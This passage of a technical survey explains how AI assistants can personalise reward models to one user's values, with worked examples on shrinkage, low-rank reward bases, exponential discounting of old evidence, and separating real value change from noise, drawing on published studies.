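Other people's records can also show a model how people tend to differ. In a low-rank reward model, everyone's reward is a mixture of the same few basis functions. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, write it in this form:

r(reply) = w₁R₁(reply) + w₂R₂(reply) + … + w_K R_K(reply)

Everyone shares the same basis functions, R, but each person has their own weights, w. The developer fits both together on many people's choices, then freezes the basis functions and fits only the weights for a new user. In the experiments, a pretrained reward model turned each reply into 4,096 numbers. A separate linear reward for Ana would need 4,096 coefficients, but with ten basis functions she needs only ten weights.

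Suppose one basis function rewards protecting time at home and another rewards advancing a career. Reply a scores 2 and 0 on them, and reply b scores 0.5 and 3. If Ana's weights are 0.7 for home and 0.3 for career, her rewards are 1.40 for a and 1.25 for b, so she slightly prefers a. If her weights are 0.4 and 0.6, the rewards are 0.8 and 2.0, so she clearly prefers b. Real basis functions are seldom this easy to interpret.

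A model that ignores who is choosing cannot satisfy everyone when people's preferences differ. In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) imagine that 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% prefer another. A single model can disappoint the same 49% every time, or alternate and disappoint everyone about half the time. Barreto and colleagues also prove a bound on how far a model's error on the training data can differ from its error on the whole population, including people who contributed no training data. Collecting more choices from the same raters cannot remove this gap, but recruiting more raters can. For a fixed number of choices, the bound is lowest when each comes from a separately drawn rater, though a developer still needs several choices from the same person to learn that person's weights.

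Bose and colleagues reported that their method predicted choices better than a model with no personal weights, but their released code had a bug. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, found that the code stored chosen replies as plain text and rejected replies as lists, with brackets and quotation marks, so a model could identify the rejected reply from its punctuation. Correcting the formatting reduced accuracy from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the pretrained reward model.

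Eldagla and colleagues then built a version that makes the shrinkage explicit. Each person's weights are the population's weights plus a personal deviation, and the training loss penalises large deviations. This version also allows negative weights, so one person can dislike what another likes, which *LoRe* rules out. On Community Alignment, a dataset of people's choices between replies, it was 3.0 percentage points more accurate than the pretrained reward model. The gain came from the population's weights, since setting every personal deviation to zero changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points, even though the median user had supplied 225 choices. For new users, fitting a deviation to five choices made predictions 1.2 points less accurate than using the population's weights alone.

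This is discouraging for anyone hoping to learn Ana's values from a few comparisons. The same method did recover strong artificial preferences that the researchers added to another dataset, PRISM, raising accuracy from 54% to 83%. Real personal differences in these datasets may be too weak for the method to detect or take a form it cannot represent.

Such differences do seem to exist. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) found that the best reward models chose the reply suited to a particular user 70–75% of the time without seeing a profile, partly because personal criteria overlap with general ones such as clarity. When given the user's true criteria in words, a model was right 98–99% of the time. Those criteria determined the correct answer, so that figure is an upper limit on what to expect in practice, but it suggests that a few clear statements from Ana about what she wants could be more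 useful than many choices between replies to everyday questions.

Better-chosen questions might also help. The algorithm in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) starts with a random comparison, then chooses each later one based on the uncertainty in its estimate of the user's weights. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) criticises earlier methods for estimating each user's weights in isolation and without a measure of uncertainty. With such a measure, a developer could use the population's weights until the estimates of Ana's own are reasonably certain.

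### Updating weights without retraining the model

Because the basis functions stay fixed, a developer can update the weights cheaply when values change. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, proposes this as a way for AI systems to keep up with a whole society:

1. Learn the basis functions and everyone's weights from a large set of choices.
2. When the AI has to respond, generate several candidate responses, have a "jury" of personal reward models rank them, and choose a winner with a voting rule.
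3. Later, put a small selection of the original questions to new participants, fit only their weights, and add their reward models to the pool of possible jurors.

Freedman tested the idea on simulated people from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries. The basis functions were six moral concerns set by hand: care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. The simulated people's weights on these concerns were also invented, with more weight on authority and purity in the 16th century and more on equality in the 21st. After the system fitted weights to each person's choices, it ordered pairs of responses to new questions as the true weights would in 91% of cases for the 16th century, 86% for the 20th and 90% for the 21st. Juries from different centuries mostly elected different responses.

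The paper also shows that if a jury includes only participants from the last ω rounds of data collection, it differs from the population by at most the sum of mistakes in the fitted weights, the chance that the jurors are atypical, and staleness. If values move by at most δ per round, staleness contributes at most (ω − 1)δ/2. With 12 monthly rounds and a movement of at most 0.1 per month, that is at most 0.55. Increasing ω includes more people but makes the jury staler.

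The same approach could suit one person, since refitting Ana's ten weights every month takes much less computation than retraining a model. Freedman did not test this. The later rounds recruit new people instead of questioning the same ones again. The simulation also assumed that the six concerns captured everything anyone cared about. If Ana develops a concern that no basis function represents, refitting the weights cannot capture it. The error bound excludes this omission because it measures distance only from the best fit the basis functions allow.

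A developer would also want to change Freedman's stabilising penalty, which pulls new weights towards zero. Shrinking all the weights together has the same effect as lowering β, so after only a few new choices the model would treat Ana as nearly indifferent. Pulling the weights towards her previous ones, or towards the population's, would preserve information from earlier data.

### Value profiles and demographic labels

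Many developers draw on data from other people more crudely, by telling the model a user's age, gender and other demographic details and relying on what it has learned about such people. Poole and Jahanbakhsh compared this with using the person's own answers to the values questionnaire. They wrote 1,501 scenarios in which someone seeks advice about a conflict between values, such as whether to arrange help for an exhausted aunt who insists that she is coping. From 959 survey respondents they selected 152 value profiles, eight for each value, that differed from one another as much as possible.

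A language model rated how strongly each piece of advice expressed each value. The researchers then calculated the rank correlation between these ratings and the person's profile, using only the values relevant to the scenario. Another model rated the logic of the advice from 1 to 5.

| What the advising model received | Correlation with the person's values | Logic |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 0.131 | 4.00 |
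| Age, gender, political affiliation and ethnicity | 0.133 | 3.95 |
| Full profile of 19 values | 0.292 | 3.64 |
| Up to two relevant values to favour and two to play down | 0.372 | 3.81 |
| The same, plus changes to the model's internal activations | 0.478 | 3.16 |
| The same prompt, plus fine-tuning for the chosen values | 0.522 | 3.41 |

Demographic labels made almost no difference. The pattern was the same with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, where the correlations were 0.064 with no information, 0.067 with demographics, 0.214 with the full profile and 0.354 with the selected values. These results may understate how much demographics help, though, because the profiles were chosen to differ as much as possible, which favours unusual people, whom group averages describe badly.

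The effect on human readers was also small. When 51 people rated the values expressed in some of the advice on a six-point scale, selecting values for the prompt raised the average rating of those values from 4.44 to 4.62. The study measured whether advice expressed a person's values, not whether that person would find it useful. It is decent evidence that a short questionnaire gives a model more useful information than a list of demographic facts, but weaker evidence that Ana would notice a difference in the advice.

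With the strongest method, the average correlation ranged from 0.41 to 0.61 depending on a person's most important value, and was lowest for people who put power, wealth or achievement first. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect that these priorities conflict with the model's default tendency to give caring, cautious advice. If Ana really does put her career first, an assistant with a perfect profile of her could still keep steering her towards family.

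### People far from the average

Shrinkage makes estimates better on average but worse for unusual people. With the earlier variances and two answers, the typical error falls from 1.4 points to 0.5 for someone exactly at the group average, but rises from 1.4 to 2.1 for someone three points away. Estimates get worse for anyone more than two points from the group average, which is about 5% of people if true scores follow a bell curve.

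More people are unusual than this suggests, because values and tastes have many dimensions. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) describes a model trained on averaged preferences when 60% of people like direct answers and 40% like caveats. It adds that someone in the minority on formality, detail and style gets a model that is wrong for them on all three. If these three preferences each split 60–40 and were independent, only 22% of people would be in the majority on all of them.

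Personalised models do not automatically solve this. In *When Personalization Meets Reality*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested several methods on eight simulated users, one of whom agreed with the majority only 33% of the time. A pooled model failed this user, a separate model for each user succeeded, and a shared model with a personal component partly succeeded. But the separate models had far more choices to learn from than Ana will ever supply, and training on one person's preferences could also damage a model's safety and reasoning. Giving a new user the model of the most similar existing user was barely better than using the pooled one. The best approach for new users was to train a model on many people so that it could adapt from few examples. With 30–300 choices from the new user, it came close to the separate models.

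Developers can also give unusual people more weight when training the shared part of a model. *PAFO* (2026) trains a personalised reward model on everyone, finds that it tends to learn the majority's preferences, and then trains copies further on each minority group's data. This requires knowing which group each person belongs to. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) avoids group labels by giving more weight to users whose choices the model predicts badly. Some of those users have distinctive values and others are merely inconsistent, so the method can amplify noise. Accuracy is not necessarily lower for small groups, though a person can still be unusual within their group. *P-GenRM* (2026) sorted users into groups with between 18 and 930 records, and its accuracy was nearly the same when every group counted equally (65.2%) as when every record did (65.3%).

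Shrinkage can turn into stereotyping, depending on which group the developer chooses. Suppose the developer compares Ana with other working mothers, whose average is 6.5, and believes they differ little from one another, with a τ² of 0.25. If Ana's two answers had averaged 3, the estimate would be 6.1, and the assistant would treat her as family-minded just after she had said the opposite. A narrower group's smaller spread pulls the estimate more strongly toward the group average, even though the group looks more relevant. A developer can reduce the pull on people whose answers lie far from the average by assuming a distribution with heavier tails than the bell curve. Asking more questions also helps. For someone three points from the original group average, going from two answers to twenty cuts the typical error from 2.1 points to 0.6.

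## How fast old evidence should lose weight

Ana's interview answers may have been accurate when she gave them 14 months ago, but she may have changed since, so each record's weight includes an age factor. If old records lose weight too slowly, the model keeps reflecting values Ana no longer holds. If they lose it too quickly, the model depends on a few recent records, and one bad week can look like a change in her priorities.

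### Sliding windows and exponential discounting

A sliding window counts all records from the last W days equally and ignores older ones. Exponential discounting instead multiplies a record's weight by the discount factor, γ, for each day of age, so a record from k days ago has the weight γᵏ. Suppose γ is 0.95 and Ana supplies the same number of records every day:

| Quantity | Formula | With γ = 0.95 |
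|---|---|---|
| Half-life of a record's weight | ln 0.5 / ln γ | 13.5 days |
| Average age of the evidence | γ / (1 − γ) | 19 days |
| Effective sample size | (1 + γ) / (1 − γ) | 39 days' worth |
| Share of the weight in the last week | 1 − γ⁷ | 30% |

If a record's weight shrinks by a factor of γ each day, the daily weights add up to 1/(1 − γ) and their squares to 1/(1 − γ²), so Kish's formula gives an effective sample size of (1 + γ)/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.95, ten years of records would be no more informative than 39 equally weighted days.

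A 39-day window has the same effective sample size and average age as discounting, so the two methods are equally precise and, if Ana changes at a steady pace, equally out of date. They differ when she changes suddenly. A week after the change, the new records have 30% of the weight under discounting but only 18% in the window. After 39 days, the window contains only new records, while the old ones still have 14% of the weight under discounting. A record in the window also counts fully one day and not at all the next, so the estimate can jump on a day when Ana did nothing.

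### The trade-off between lag and variance

Suppose Ana's true score moves by δ a day, and she supplies one record a day with noise variance v. The estimate describes her as she was, on average, γ/(1 − γ) days ago, so it lags behind by δ times that number. Its variance is v divided by the effective sample size. Together:

average squared error = [δγ / (1 − γ)]² + v(1 − γ) / (1 + γ)

Raising γ increases the first term and reduces the second. The table uses a noise variance of 12, the same as for Ana's choices between replies, and a drift of 0.01 points a day (3.65 points a year).

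| γ | Half-life in days | Lag | Standard error from noise | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 6.6 | 0.09 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 0.95 | 13.5 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| 0.97 | 22.8 | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 0.99 | 0.25 | 1.02 |

The best γ here is about 0.97. When γ is close to 1, the best value of 1 − γ is roughly (2δ/√v)^(2/3), so old evidence should lose weight faster when values drift faster, and more slowly when records are noisier. If Ana's values drifted ten times more slowly, the best half-life would rise from about 21 days to about 100.

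These figures assume that the errors in Ana's records are independent, but in a deadline week they are not. Suppose her daily records averaged 7 until a week ago and 2 since then. With γ = 0.95, the estimate falls to 5.5, although that week is only one of about 61. The interview can't correct the estimate, because after 420 days each answer keeps less than a billionth of its original weight. The discounted model overfits to recent events because it gives too little weight to the older records that would have shown the week to be unusual. The standard error doesn't reveal the problem either, because it is calculated as if the seven days were independent, when they share one cause.

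### Discounting in preference training

Son and colleagues build the discount into direct preference optimisation. They let the reward in the Bradley-Terry model change over time and aim for the reward at the present step, T. A choice that Ana made at step t then contributes to the loss as follows:

loss = −Σ γ^(T − t − 1) · log σ(r(chosen reply) − r(rejected reply))

As γ approaches 1, the method becomes ordinary DPO. Son and colleagues note that it could also target a date other than the present by discounting records from before and after that date, which would suit a developer who wants to serve the values Ana held at the outset.

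For their theoretical guarantee they set the discount factor to:

γ = 1 − √(B / (dT))

Here d is the number of parameters that describe the person's preferences, and B is the drift budget, an upper limit on the total distance those parameters move over the T steps. Faster drift again means a heavier discount. The formula's weakness is that the developer must know B in advance, and B depends on how much Ana has changed. Because of the square root, a budget four times too large makes 1 − γ only twice too large.

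The guarantee limits regret, which is the expected reward the trained model loses compared with the best model for the person's current preferences. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the limit grows in proportion to d and to the square root of the drift budget, and shrinks with the fourth root of the number of records. Halving the limit for a given budget takes 16 times as many records, whereas standard methods for unchanging preferences need only four times as many. The proof covers simple models whose scores are linear in fixed features, and assumes roughly the same number of records at every step.

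In a synthetic test, the researchers generated 20 comparisons at each of 100 steps from preferences with eight parameters. The true preferences shifted gradually during the middle third of the steps and stayed fixed before and after. Ordinary DPO did worst on new comparisons at step 101. Discounting kept accuracy above 80% for any γ from 0.5 to 0.97. The drift in this test amounts to a budget of about 3.1, for which the formula gives a γ of 0.94, within that range. Sliding windows were more sensitive to their setting. A window of 33 steps, about the length of the last stable period, eventually matched discounting but needed more training. Windows long enough to include comparisons from the shift did worse.

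A wide range of γ values worked well largely because there was so much data. Even at γ = 0.5, the effective sample size was three steps, or 60 comparisons. Ana makes a choice about every three days, so a daily γ of 0.5 would leave her developer with the equivalent of one choice.

Son and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat, a language model from 2023, on three datasets with artificial drift:

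- **Countries:** The labels moved gradually from American survey opinions to German, Japanese or Brazilian ones. With γ = 0.95, accuracy on held-out pairs stayed above 60%, compared with about 55% without discounting. Adding the time step to the prompt made no meaningful difference.
- **Reward models:** One reward model labelled the earlier pairs and a different one the later pairs. When the two disagreed on 70% of pairs or fewer, discounting made little difference. When they disagreed on nearly all pairs and the switch came late, ordinary DPO mostly learned the old labels.
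- **Helpfulness and safety:** The labels switched from a score for helpfulness to a score for safety. Discounting was more than ten percentage points better when the change was gradual.

The largest gaps, about 20 points, came after late and sudden switches. On these datasets, discounting did as well as ordinary DPO even when there was no drift.

But these experiments simulated change by switching between countries or reward models, not by following people who changed their minds. Such a switch can reverse most labels at once, which is a more drastic change than most people go through. For the helpfulness and safety data, the researchers also used the step at which the change occurred, c, to set γ = 1 − ln(100)/(100 − c), but Ana's developer doesn't know when her change occurred. For a change at step 80, γ would be 0.77, and choices from before the change would have less than 1% of the weight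 of a new one.

### Koren's case against discounting

The best-known evidence against discounting old evidence comes from *Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics* (Koren, 2009), which analysed more than 100 million dated film ratings given by about half a million Netflix customers between 1999 and 2005. Each customer's test ratings came later than their training ratings, so a method that tracked current tastes well should have had an advantage.

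Koren tried a range of exponential decay rates on two kinds of recommender. Predictions improved as the decay became gentler and were best with no decay. Koren gives no figures for these trials but calls the finding consistent. Customers' tastes and use of the rating scale did change over the years. But many of their old preferences still held, and each customer had supplied so few ratings that discarding old ones removed more useful information than noise.

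The alternative is to model the changes. In the simplest version, a customer's tendency to give high or low ratings has three parts:

tendency on day t = stable part + gradual drift up to day t + effect of day t alone

The model includes the third part because ratings that a customer gives on the same day tend to cluster around one value. Koren suggests that this might be due to the customer's mood, the influence of one rating on the next, or a different family member giving the ratings. Fitting all three parts together lets the third part absorb whatever was peculiar to a given day, so that day's ratings distort the stable part less. The errors below are for predictions that use only such general tendencies and ignore which films suit which customer.

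| What the model allows to change | Prediction error, in stars |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.9799 |
| The general popularity of each film | 0.9771 |
| Also a gradual drift in each customer's ratings | 0.9731 |
| Also a separate effect for each customer on each day | 0.9605 |

The single-day effects reduced the error about three times as much as the gradual drift did. When Koren gave customers' tastes in films the same three parts, the error of the best model fell from 0.8911 to 0.8799. With these parts, even a version with 10 taste dimensions beat a standard model with 200. The later journal version of *Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics* reports that these methods played a significant part in the solution that won Netflix's prize contest.

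In the general objective, Son and colleagues make the weight, w, depend on time. Koren instead makes the prediction inside the loss, ℓ, depend on time and weights the error on every past rating equally, so the model has to account for what the customer wanted in 2001 as well as in 2005. A second type of recommender predicts a rating from the customer's ratings of similar films. In this type, the influence of one rating on another decreases with the time between them, at a rate the model learns for each customer. Koren argues against giving old ratings less weight in the loss, even for customers who change quickly, because two films that someone liked in the same week are probably related, however long ago that week was.

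This last argument is weaker for Ana because it is about preserving knowledge of films, which is shared across all customers. Her developer can get both benefits by fitting the shared parts of a model, such as the basis functions in a low-rank reward model, to everyone's full history and discounting old data only when estimating her personal weights. The argument from scarcity does apply to her. The two sets of results also conflict less than they seem to. A γ near 1 is better when records are few and drift is slow, which is consistent with the Netflix data, and a lower γ is better when records are abundant and preferences reverse completely.

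Recent evidence from real writing falls between the two. In *WASP*, Xie, Liao and colleagues (2026) gave a language model different parts of an author's history and measured its loss on that author's later text, where a lower loss means better prediction.

| History in the prompt | Amazon reviews | Scientific abstracts |
|---|---|---|
| The author's most recent texts | 2.451 | 1.993 |
| A random earlier batch | 2.474 | 2.041 |
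| The author's oldest texts | 2.497 | 2.054 |
| None | 2.523 | 2.046 |

The oldest reviews still gave about a third of the benefit of the newest, but using the oldest abstracts was slightly worse than using none, perhaps because researchers change topics. The similarity between two reviews by the same person fell only from 0.49 for reviews less than a week apart to 0.44 for those more than two years apart. A half-life of two weeks would be far too short for evidence that ages this slowly, though reviews reflect style and subject matter more than values.

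### Forgetting in continual training

A developer can discount old records without ever choosing a γ. Suppose the model keeps a running estimate of Ana's score and moves it a fraction η of the way towards each new record:

new estimate = (1 − η) × old estimate + η × new record

With a constant learning rate η, each update multiplies the influence of earlier records by 1 − η, so a learning rate of 0.05 gives a discount factor of 0.95 per update. Training a neural network on a stream of new data has a similar effect, but how much influence the old data loses depends on how much the new data conflicts with it.

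Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, train a model this way on ordinary conversation. After the user replies to an answer, the method gives the same model that reply and recomputes the probability of each word in its original answer. Training then raises the probability of words that became more likely and lowers that of words that became less likely. If Ana answers a draft email with "make it more formal", words such as "Hey" become less likely next time. A follow-up unrelated to the answer hardly changes the model.

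In one experiment, a small model, Qwen3-4B, summarised posts for a simulated user who liked concise, casual answers for beginners. A larger model, Qwen3-8B, wrote the user's replies and judged the results. The judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's more than 85% of the time after 50 interactions, and more than 95% of the time after 200. In another run, the researchers reversed the user's preference after 250 interactions, and the model quickly reversed what it had learned. New updates overwrote the old ones, although nothing in the method detects a change in preference or sets a discount for old evidence.

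The model forgets some things faster than others. In a third experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 played a user who introduced three preferences one after another, each for 500 interactions, and the model kept the earlier ones while learning the later ones. The preferences were for no emojis, no filler praise, and short answers with little formatting. This was a fairly easy test, because a plain, brief answer satisfies all three.

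This speed is impressive for learning style but risky for learning values. Someone who uses an assistant heavily could have 50 interactions in a week, and the simulated users never had an unusual week. If a real user's behavior changed temporarily because of a deadline, the method would treat it as a reversed preference. *SPRInG* (2026) describes one safeguard, a system that scores how new each interaction is to the current model and trains only on those that appear to show genuine change.

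### Why one rate does not fit everything

A discount factor implies a claim about how changeable a person is. Suppose Ana's score takes a small random step each day, with variance q, and she supplies one record a day. Exponential discounting is then the best way to average the records, and the right γ satisfies:

(1 − γ)² / γ = q / v

With a noise variance of 12, a γ of 0.95 is right for something that typically moves 3.4 points in a year, and a γ of 0.99 is right for something that moves 0.7. Ana's taste in restaurants might move 3.4 points in a year, but the same movement in how she ranks family and career would be a third of the scale. If a developer uses 0.95 for everything, the model will be about right on restaurants but will treat noise as changes in her values, while with 0.99 for everything, it will recommend restaurants based on outdated tastes.

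Records of people's interests also suggest that old evidence should lose weight at several rates. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026), a test of personal assistants, classifies 77% of preference histories as reinforced (the user repeatedly returned to the same category), 13% as fading, and 1% as brief bursts. *An Efficient LLM-based Evolutional Recommendation with Locate-Forget-Update Paradigm* (2025) reports that rates also differ between people, since active users' preferences keep shifting while inactive users' preferences stay stable. Some memory systems use several decay rates at once for this reason.

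Another option is to discount old evidence only where it has led to wrong predictions. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy (2026), in *PEARL*, describe a user who changes their mind about how long answers should be but not about how formal. A uniform discount makes the system less sure of both, so it has to relearn the unchanged preference about formality. Their system chooses among replies, receives a rating only for the one it chose, and tracks how uncertain it is about each combination of features. When a prediction is further off than usual for that user, it raises its uncertainty only for the features of that reply. They calculate that if 5 of 128 dimensions have changed, a uniform discount adds roughly 25 times as much uncertainty to achieve the same relearning.

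They tested this on PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people rated replies from 21 language models, after inverting the ratings of half the users. On a scale from 0 to 1, the replies their system chose had an average rating of 0.641, compared with 0.616 for a version without selective forgetting, 0.560 for the best sliding window, and 0.542 for random choice. The comparison with the sliding window favors selective forgetting in one respect, because the best window held only 1,000 interactions, less than one per user. The experiment also doesn't quite test selective forgetting, since inverting all of someone's ratings changes everything they like, not just one part of it.

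Xie and colleagues tested something closer to a partial change. They built artificial users who liked or disliked four film genres and later reversed some of these preferences without mentioning the others. A model trained to update itself from successive batches predicted both the reversed and the unmentioned preferences correctly at least 99% of the time. A version trained on unordered histories predicted 99% of the unmentioned preferences correctly but only 1% of the reversed ones. The users stated their likes and dislikes outright, so the test shows that a model can learn which old preferences to discard when the evidence is clear.

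A single old batch such as Ana's interview needs different treatment from a steady stream. Exponential discounting suits a stream because each day's records replace the previous day's. If little comparable evidence has arrived since the interview, nothing has replaced it, and its age only makes it less certain. The developer can express this by adding the accumulated drift to the earlier formula for a stream's total weight:

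total weight = 1 / (b + v/n + q × age)

The interview had 20 answers, a bias variance of 1 and a noise variance of 4, so its weight was 0.83 when new. If Ana's ranking of family and career typically moves 0.7 points a year, 420 days of drift lower that weight to 0.59. The interview then keeps 70% of its original weight instead of less than a billionth.

### Choosing γ by testing on later data

A developer who doesn't know how fast Ana changes can let her later records decide:

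1. Sort the records by date and choose a cut-off.
2. For each candidate γ, fit the model to the records before the cut-off.
3. Measure how well each version predicts the records that come after it.
4. Move the cut-off forward, repeat, and keep the γ with the lowest average loss.

The test data must come from a later period than the training data. With a random split, the model would train on some of Ana's deadline messages and be tested on the rest, so it could score well by memorising that week. Xie and colleagues avoid this by testing each update on the next batch of texts. They also average within each user before averaging across users, so people with long histories don't dominate the average.

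The best γ also depends on the time between the cut-off and the test. During a deadline, today's messages best predict tomorrow's, so a test on the next day favours a low γ. A test on records from three months later favours a higher one, because by then the deadline is over. If Ana will mostly ask the assistant about plans for the coming months, the three-month test is the relevant one. Similarly, the γ that best predicts clicks may be wrong for values, so the test set should contain considered answers wherever possible.

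As with the mixture weight α, Ana has too few held-back choices for a test on them to distinguish a γ of 0.97 from one of 0.99. It is better to choose a rate for each kind of value using data from many users, and to adjust it for Ana only as her own records accumulate.

### Bursts and gaps

The formulas for a steady stream fail when records arrive unevenly. Ana sent 15 messages during her deadline week, with an average score of 2, while her 120 choices, with an average of 6, are spread over a year. With γ = 0.95, the messages have two-thirds of the combined weight because so many were sent in one recent week.

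One remedy, based on Koren's single-day effects, is to let all the records from one week share an error. Suppose Ana's weeks differ by about 2 points for temporary reasons, a variance of 4, and each message or choice has a noise variance of 12. A week with n records then has a total weight of 1/(4 + 12/n), before any discount for age. An ordinary week, with two or three choices, gets 0.11. The deadline week has over six times as many records but gets 0.21, only about twice the weight.

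| Estimate from messages and choices | γ = 0.95 | γ = 0.99 | No discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every record has an independent error | 3.3 | 4.8 | 5.6 |
| Records from the same week share an error | 4.5 | 5.5 | 5.9 |

The shared error helps most when old evidence is discounted heavily, but it can't compensate for a γ that is too low. At γ = 0.95, too few effective weeks remain for any one of them to look unusual.

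Bursts do more damage when the system measures age in records or updates instead of days, as continual training does. With a learning rate of 0.05 per message, a burst of 15 messages would get 54% of the weight, compared with 30% for a week of one message a day.

Measuring age in days causes the opposite problem during a gap. If Ana goes on holiday for a month without using the assistant, a γ of 0.95 reduces all her records to 21% of their weight. Their average doesn't change, but the group average has more influence on the estimate. If the group average is 5 and counts as four records, the estimate from her choices would fall from 5.6 to 5.3 while she was away. The developer can prevent this by reducing the group average's weight at the same rate, but should do so only if a month without records is no reason to be less sure about Ana.

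## Telling a lasting change from noise or a passing event

A discount factor assumes that values drift at a steady pace, but Ana's might stay the same for a year and then shift in the month a parent falls ill. When her recent records disagree with older ones, she may have answered carelessly, something temporary such as the deadline may have swayed her, or her values may have changed. The model should stop relying on the older records only if her values have changed.

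### How often people contradict themselves

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. Eight features described each patient, such as years on the waiting list, number of children and past violent crimes. Of 1,410 participants, 404 passed the attention checks and completed three to five sessions, spread over up to two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons. Six of them came up twice in every session, with the patients and features reordered so that participants would not recognise the repeats.

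On average, participants strayed from their most common answer 6–20% of the time, depending on the comparison. They were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient, and less consistent when the features split evenly. The formula with β predicts this pattern even for someone whose values never change, because choices between nearly equal options are more random. If someone strays from their usual answer 20% of the time, two of their answers to the same question would differ 32% of the time. One reversed answer to a hard question is therefore weak evidence that Ana has changed.

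Keswani and colleagues also fitted a simple model to each person's choices in each session. Models from sessions further apart tended to agree less, but the correlation was weak (−0.12). The researchers then split the participants near the median on both the stability of their repeated answers and the stability of their fitted models.

| Answers | Fitted model | People | What happened over the sessions |
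|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | They relied more and more on the feature they considered most important |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | The same, but they started out using more features |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | They used many features throughout, with little change |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | They used many features and kept changing how much each one counted |

Models trained to predict choices did worst on the last group. With a separate model for each person, the error rate for that group was 16 percentage points higher than for the first group. With one language model trained on everybody, the gap was 5 points, but that model made more errors for all four groups. Part of the gap is unavoidable, since even a model that always predicts a person's usual answer will be wrong whenever they give a different one. But in three of four tests, errors for the last group also increased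 with the number of questions since training. Noise that stays the same from day to day would not cause this increase.

The first two groups show why choices alone can't explain a change. People who are tired may save effort by looking only at the most important feature. People who have thought carefully may conclude that only this feature matters. Both groups would make the same choices in the same order, so no analysis of those choices could tell them apart, even with more data. A developer whose model is meant to serve the person's present values would want to ignore the first kind of change and follow the second. Keswani and colleagues conclude that developers also need to collect people's reasons.

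Repeating questions at different intervals solves part of the problem. Suppose Ana gives conflicting answers to 18% of questions that she sees twice within an hour, and to 30% of those she sees a month apart. If her answers are equally noisy in both cases, and c is the share of her preferences that reversed during the month, then:

0.30 = 0.18(1 − c) + 0.82c

This makes c about 19%. Some of those preferences may have reversed only because she was in a different mood the second time, so the developer needs a third round. Preferences that depended on her mood will tend to go back, while lasting changes will remain.

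### Differences between situations

Ana can also act differently in different situations without changing. Psychologists distinguish traits, which stay much the same across situations, from states, which a situation brings out. In *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the balance between the two in 5,001 Reddit posts, three from each of 1,667 people writing in different forums. Two tools extracted psychological features from every post, and a language model used those features to fill in questionnaires as if it were the post's author. The questionnaires covered 26 dimensions, including ten of Schwartz's values.

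About 74% of the variation in scores was between posts by the same person, and 26% was between people. The pattern was the same for values and personality. The 74% includes measurement error, so it isn't strong evidence that situations matter more than character. The 26% is also suspiciously close to what pure noise would give. If everyone were identical and the scores were random, the variance of people's three-post averages would still be a third of the variance of single posts. Counting that as real differences would put the share between people at (1/3) / (1 + 1/3), or 25%.

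Harry and colleagues acknowledge that their 26% is probably an upper limit. In *Personas Are Not People*, Harry and Feng (2026) corrected for the small number of posts and found that only about 1% of the variation in five personality traits was between people. The measurements were too poor for this to show that people have no lasting traits. When the two tools scored the same dimension of the same post, their scores had an average correlation of 0.06.

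Some of the variation between situations was real. For example, posts in a forum about suicide scored higher on neuroticism, and posts in one about personal finance scored higher on security and achievement. This is a good reason to record the situation each message came from, but the study gives no usable figure for how much of Ana's behaviour reflects lasting values.

A language model that works from a fixed profile can make the opposite mistake. When Harry and Feng had a model act out people described by one unchanging trait, 91% of the variation in its behaviour was between people, so each simulated person acted almost the same in every situation. An assistant that relied on a profile like this for Ana could easily mistake an ordinary change in her situation for a change in her.

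Harry and Feng prove that a fixed profile written without knowledge of how a person reacts to particular situations cannot capture those reactions. Their own alternative, which first picks the side of a person that a situation brings out, did not capture them either. But Ana's developer may have records of her reactions. If she scored about 2 in each of her last four deadline weeks and returned to 7 every time, another 2 during a deadline is not a sign of lasting change.

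### What happens to preferences after an event

Events are a natural place to look for lasting change. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) followed 160 people for 13 weeks. In seven surveys about two weeks apart, participants rated 52 everyday preferences, from food to work style and risk, on a seven-point scale. Each time, they also named a new experience they expected to have before the next survey and rated six preferences it might affect. They rated the same six again in that survey. The published data contain 83,024 ratings.

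For 470 of these events, the experience had happened or was under way and all the ratings were complete. Li and colleagues counted an event as changing someone's preferences if two to five of the six ratings moved by at least three points. By this definition, 17.5% of events did so (with a 95% confidence interval of 13.2–21.9%). The result depends heavily on how far a rating has to move:

| Minimum move, in points | Share of events with two to five such moves | Average number of ratings that moved this far in those events |
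|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.6% | 3.9 |
| 2 | 45.7% | 3.0 |
| 3 | 17.5% | 2.6 |
| 4 | 6.6% | 2.6 |

The events may not have caused the moves that followed them. Li and colleagues do not report how often ratings moved this far without an event, and they left cancelled events, which would have been a useful comparison, out of the calculation. If each rating had an independent 13% chance of moving three points at random, noise alone would produce the 17.5%, but those events would average 2.2 large moves instead of the 2.6 observed. The moves therefore seem to share causes, which could include the event or a rushed survey.

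The calculation also extends only two weeks ahead, so it can't show which shifts lasted. The participants were unusual in that 87% worked in data annotation or AI training and nearly all were under 40. Most importantly, a liking for spicy food may change much more easily than a value. Values are stable in Schwartz's theory, but neither the Reddit study nor this one measured the same person's values a year or more apart. A developer would need measurements like that to judge Ana's 14-month-old interview.

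### Bayesian change detection

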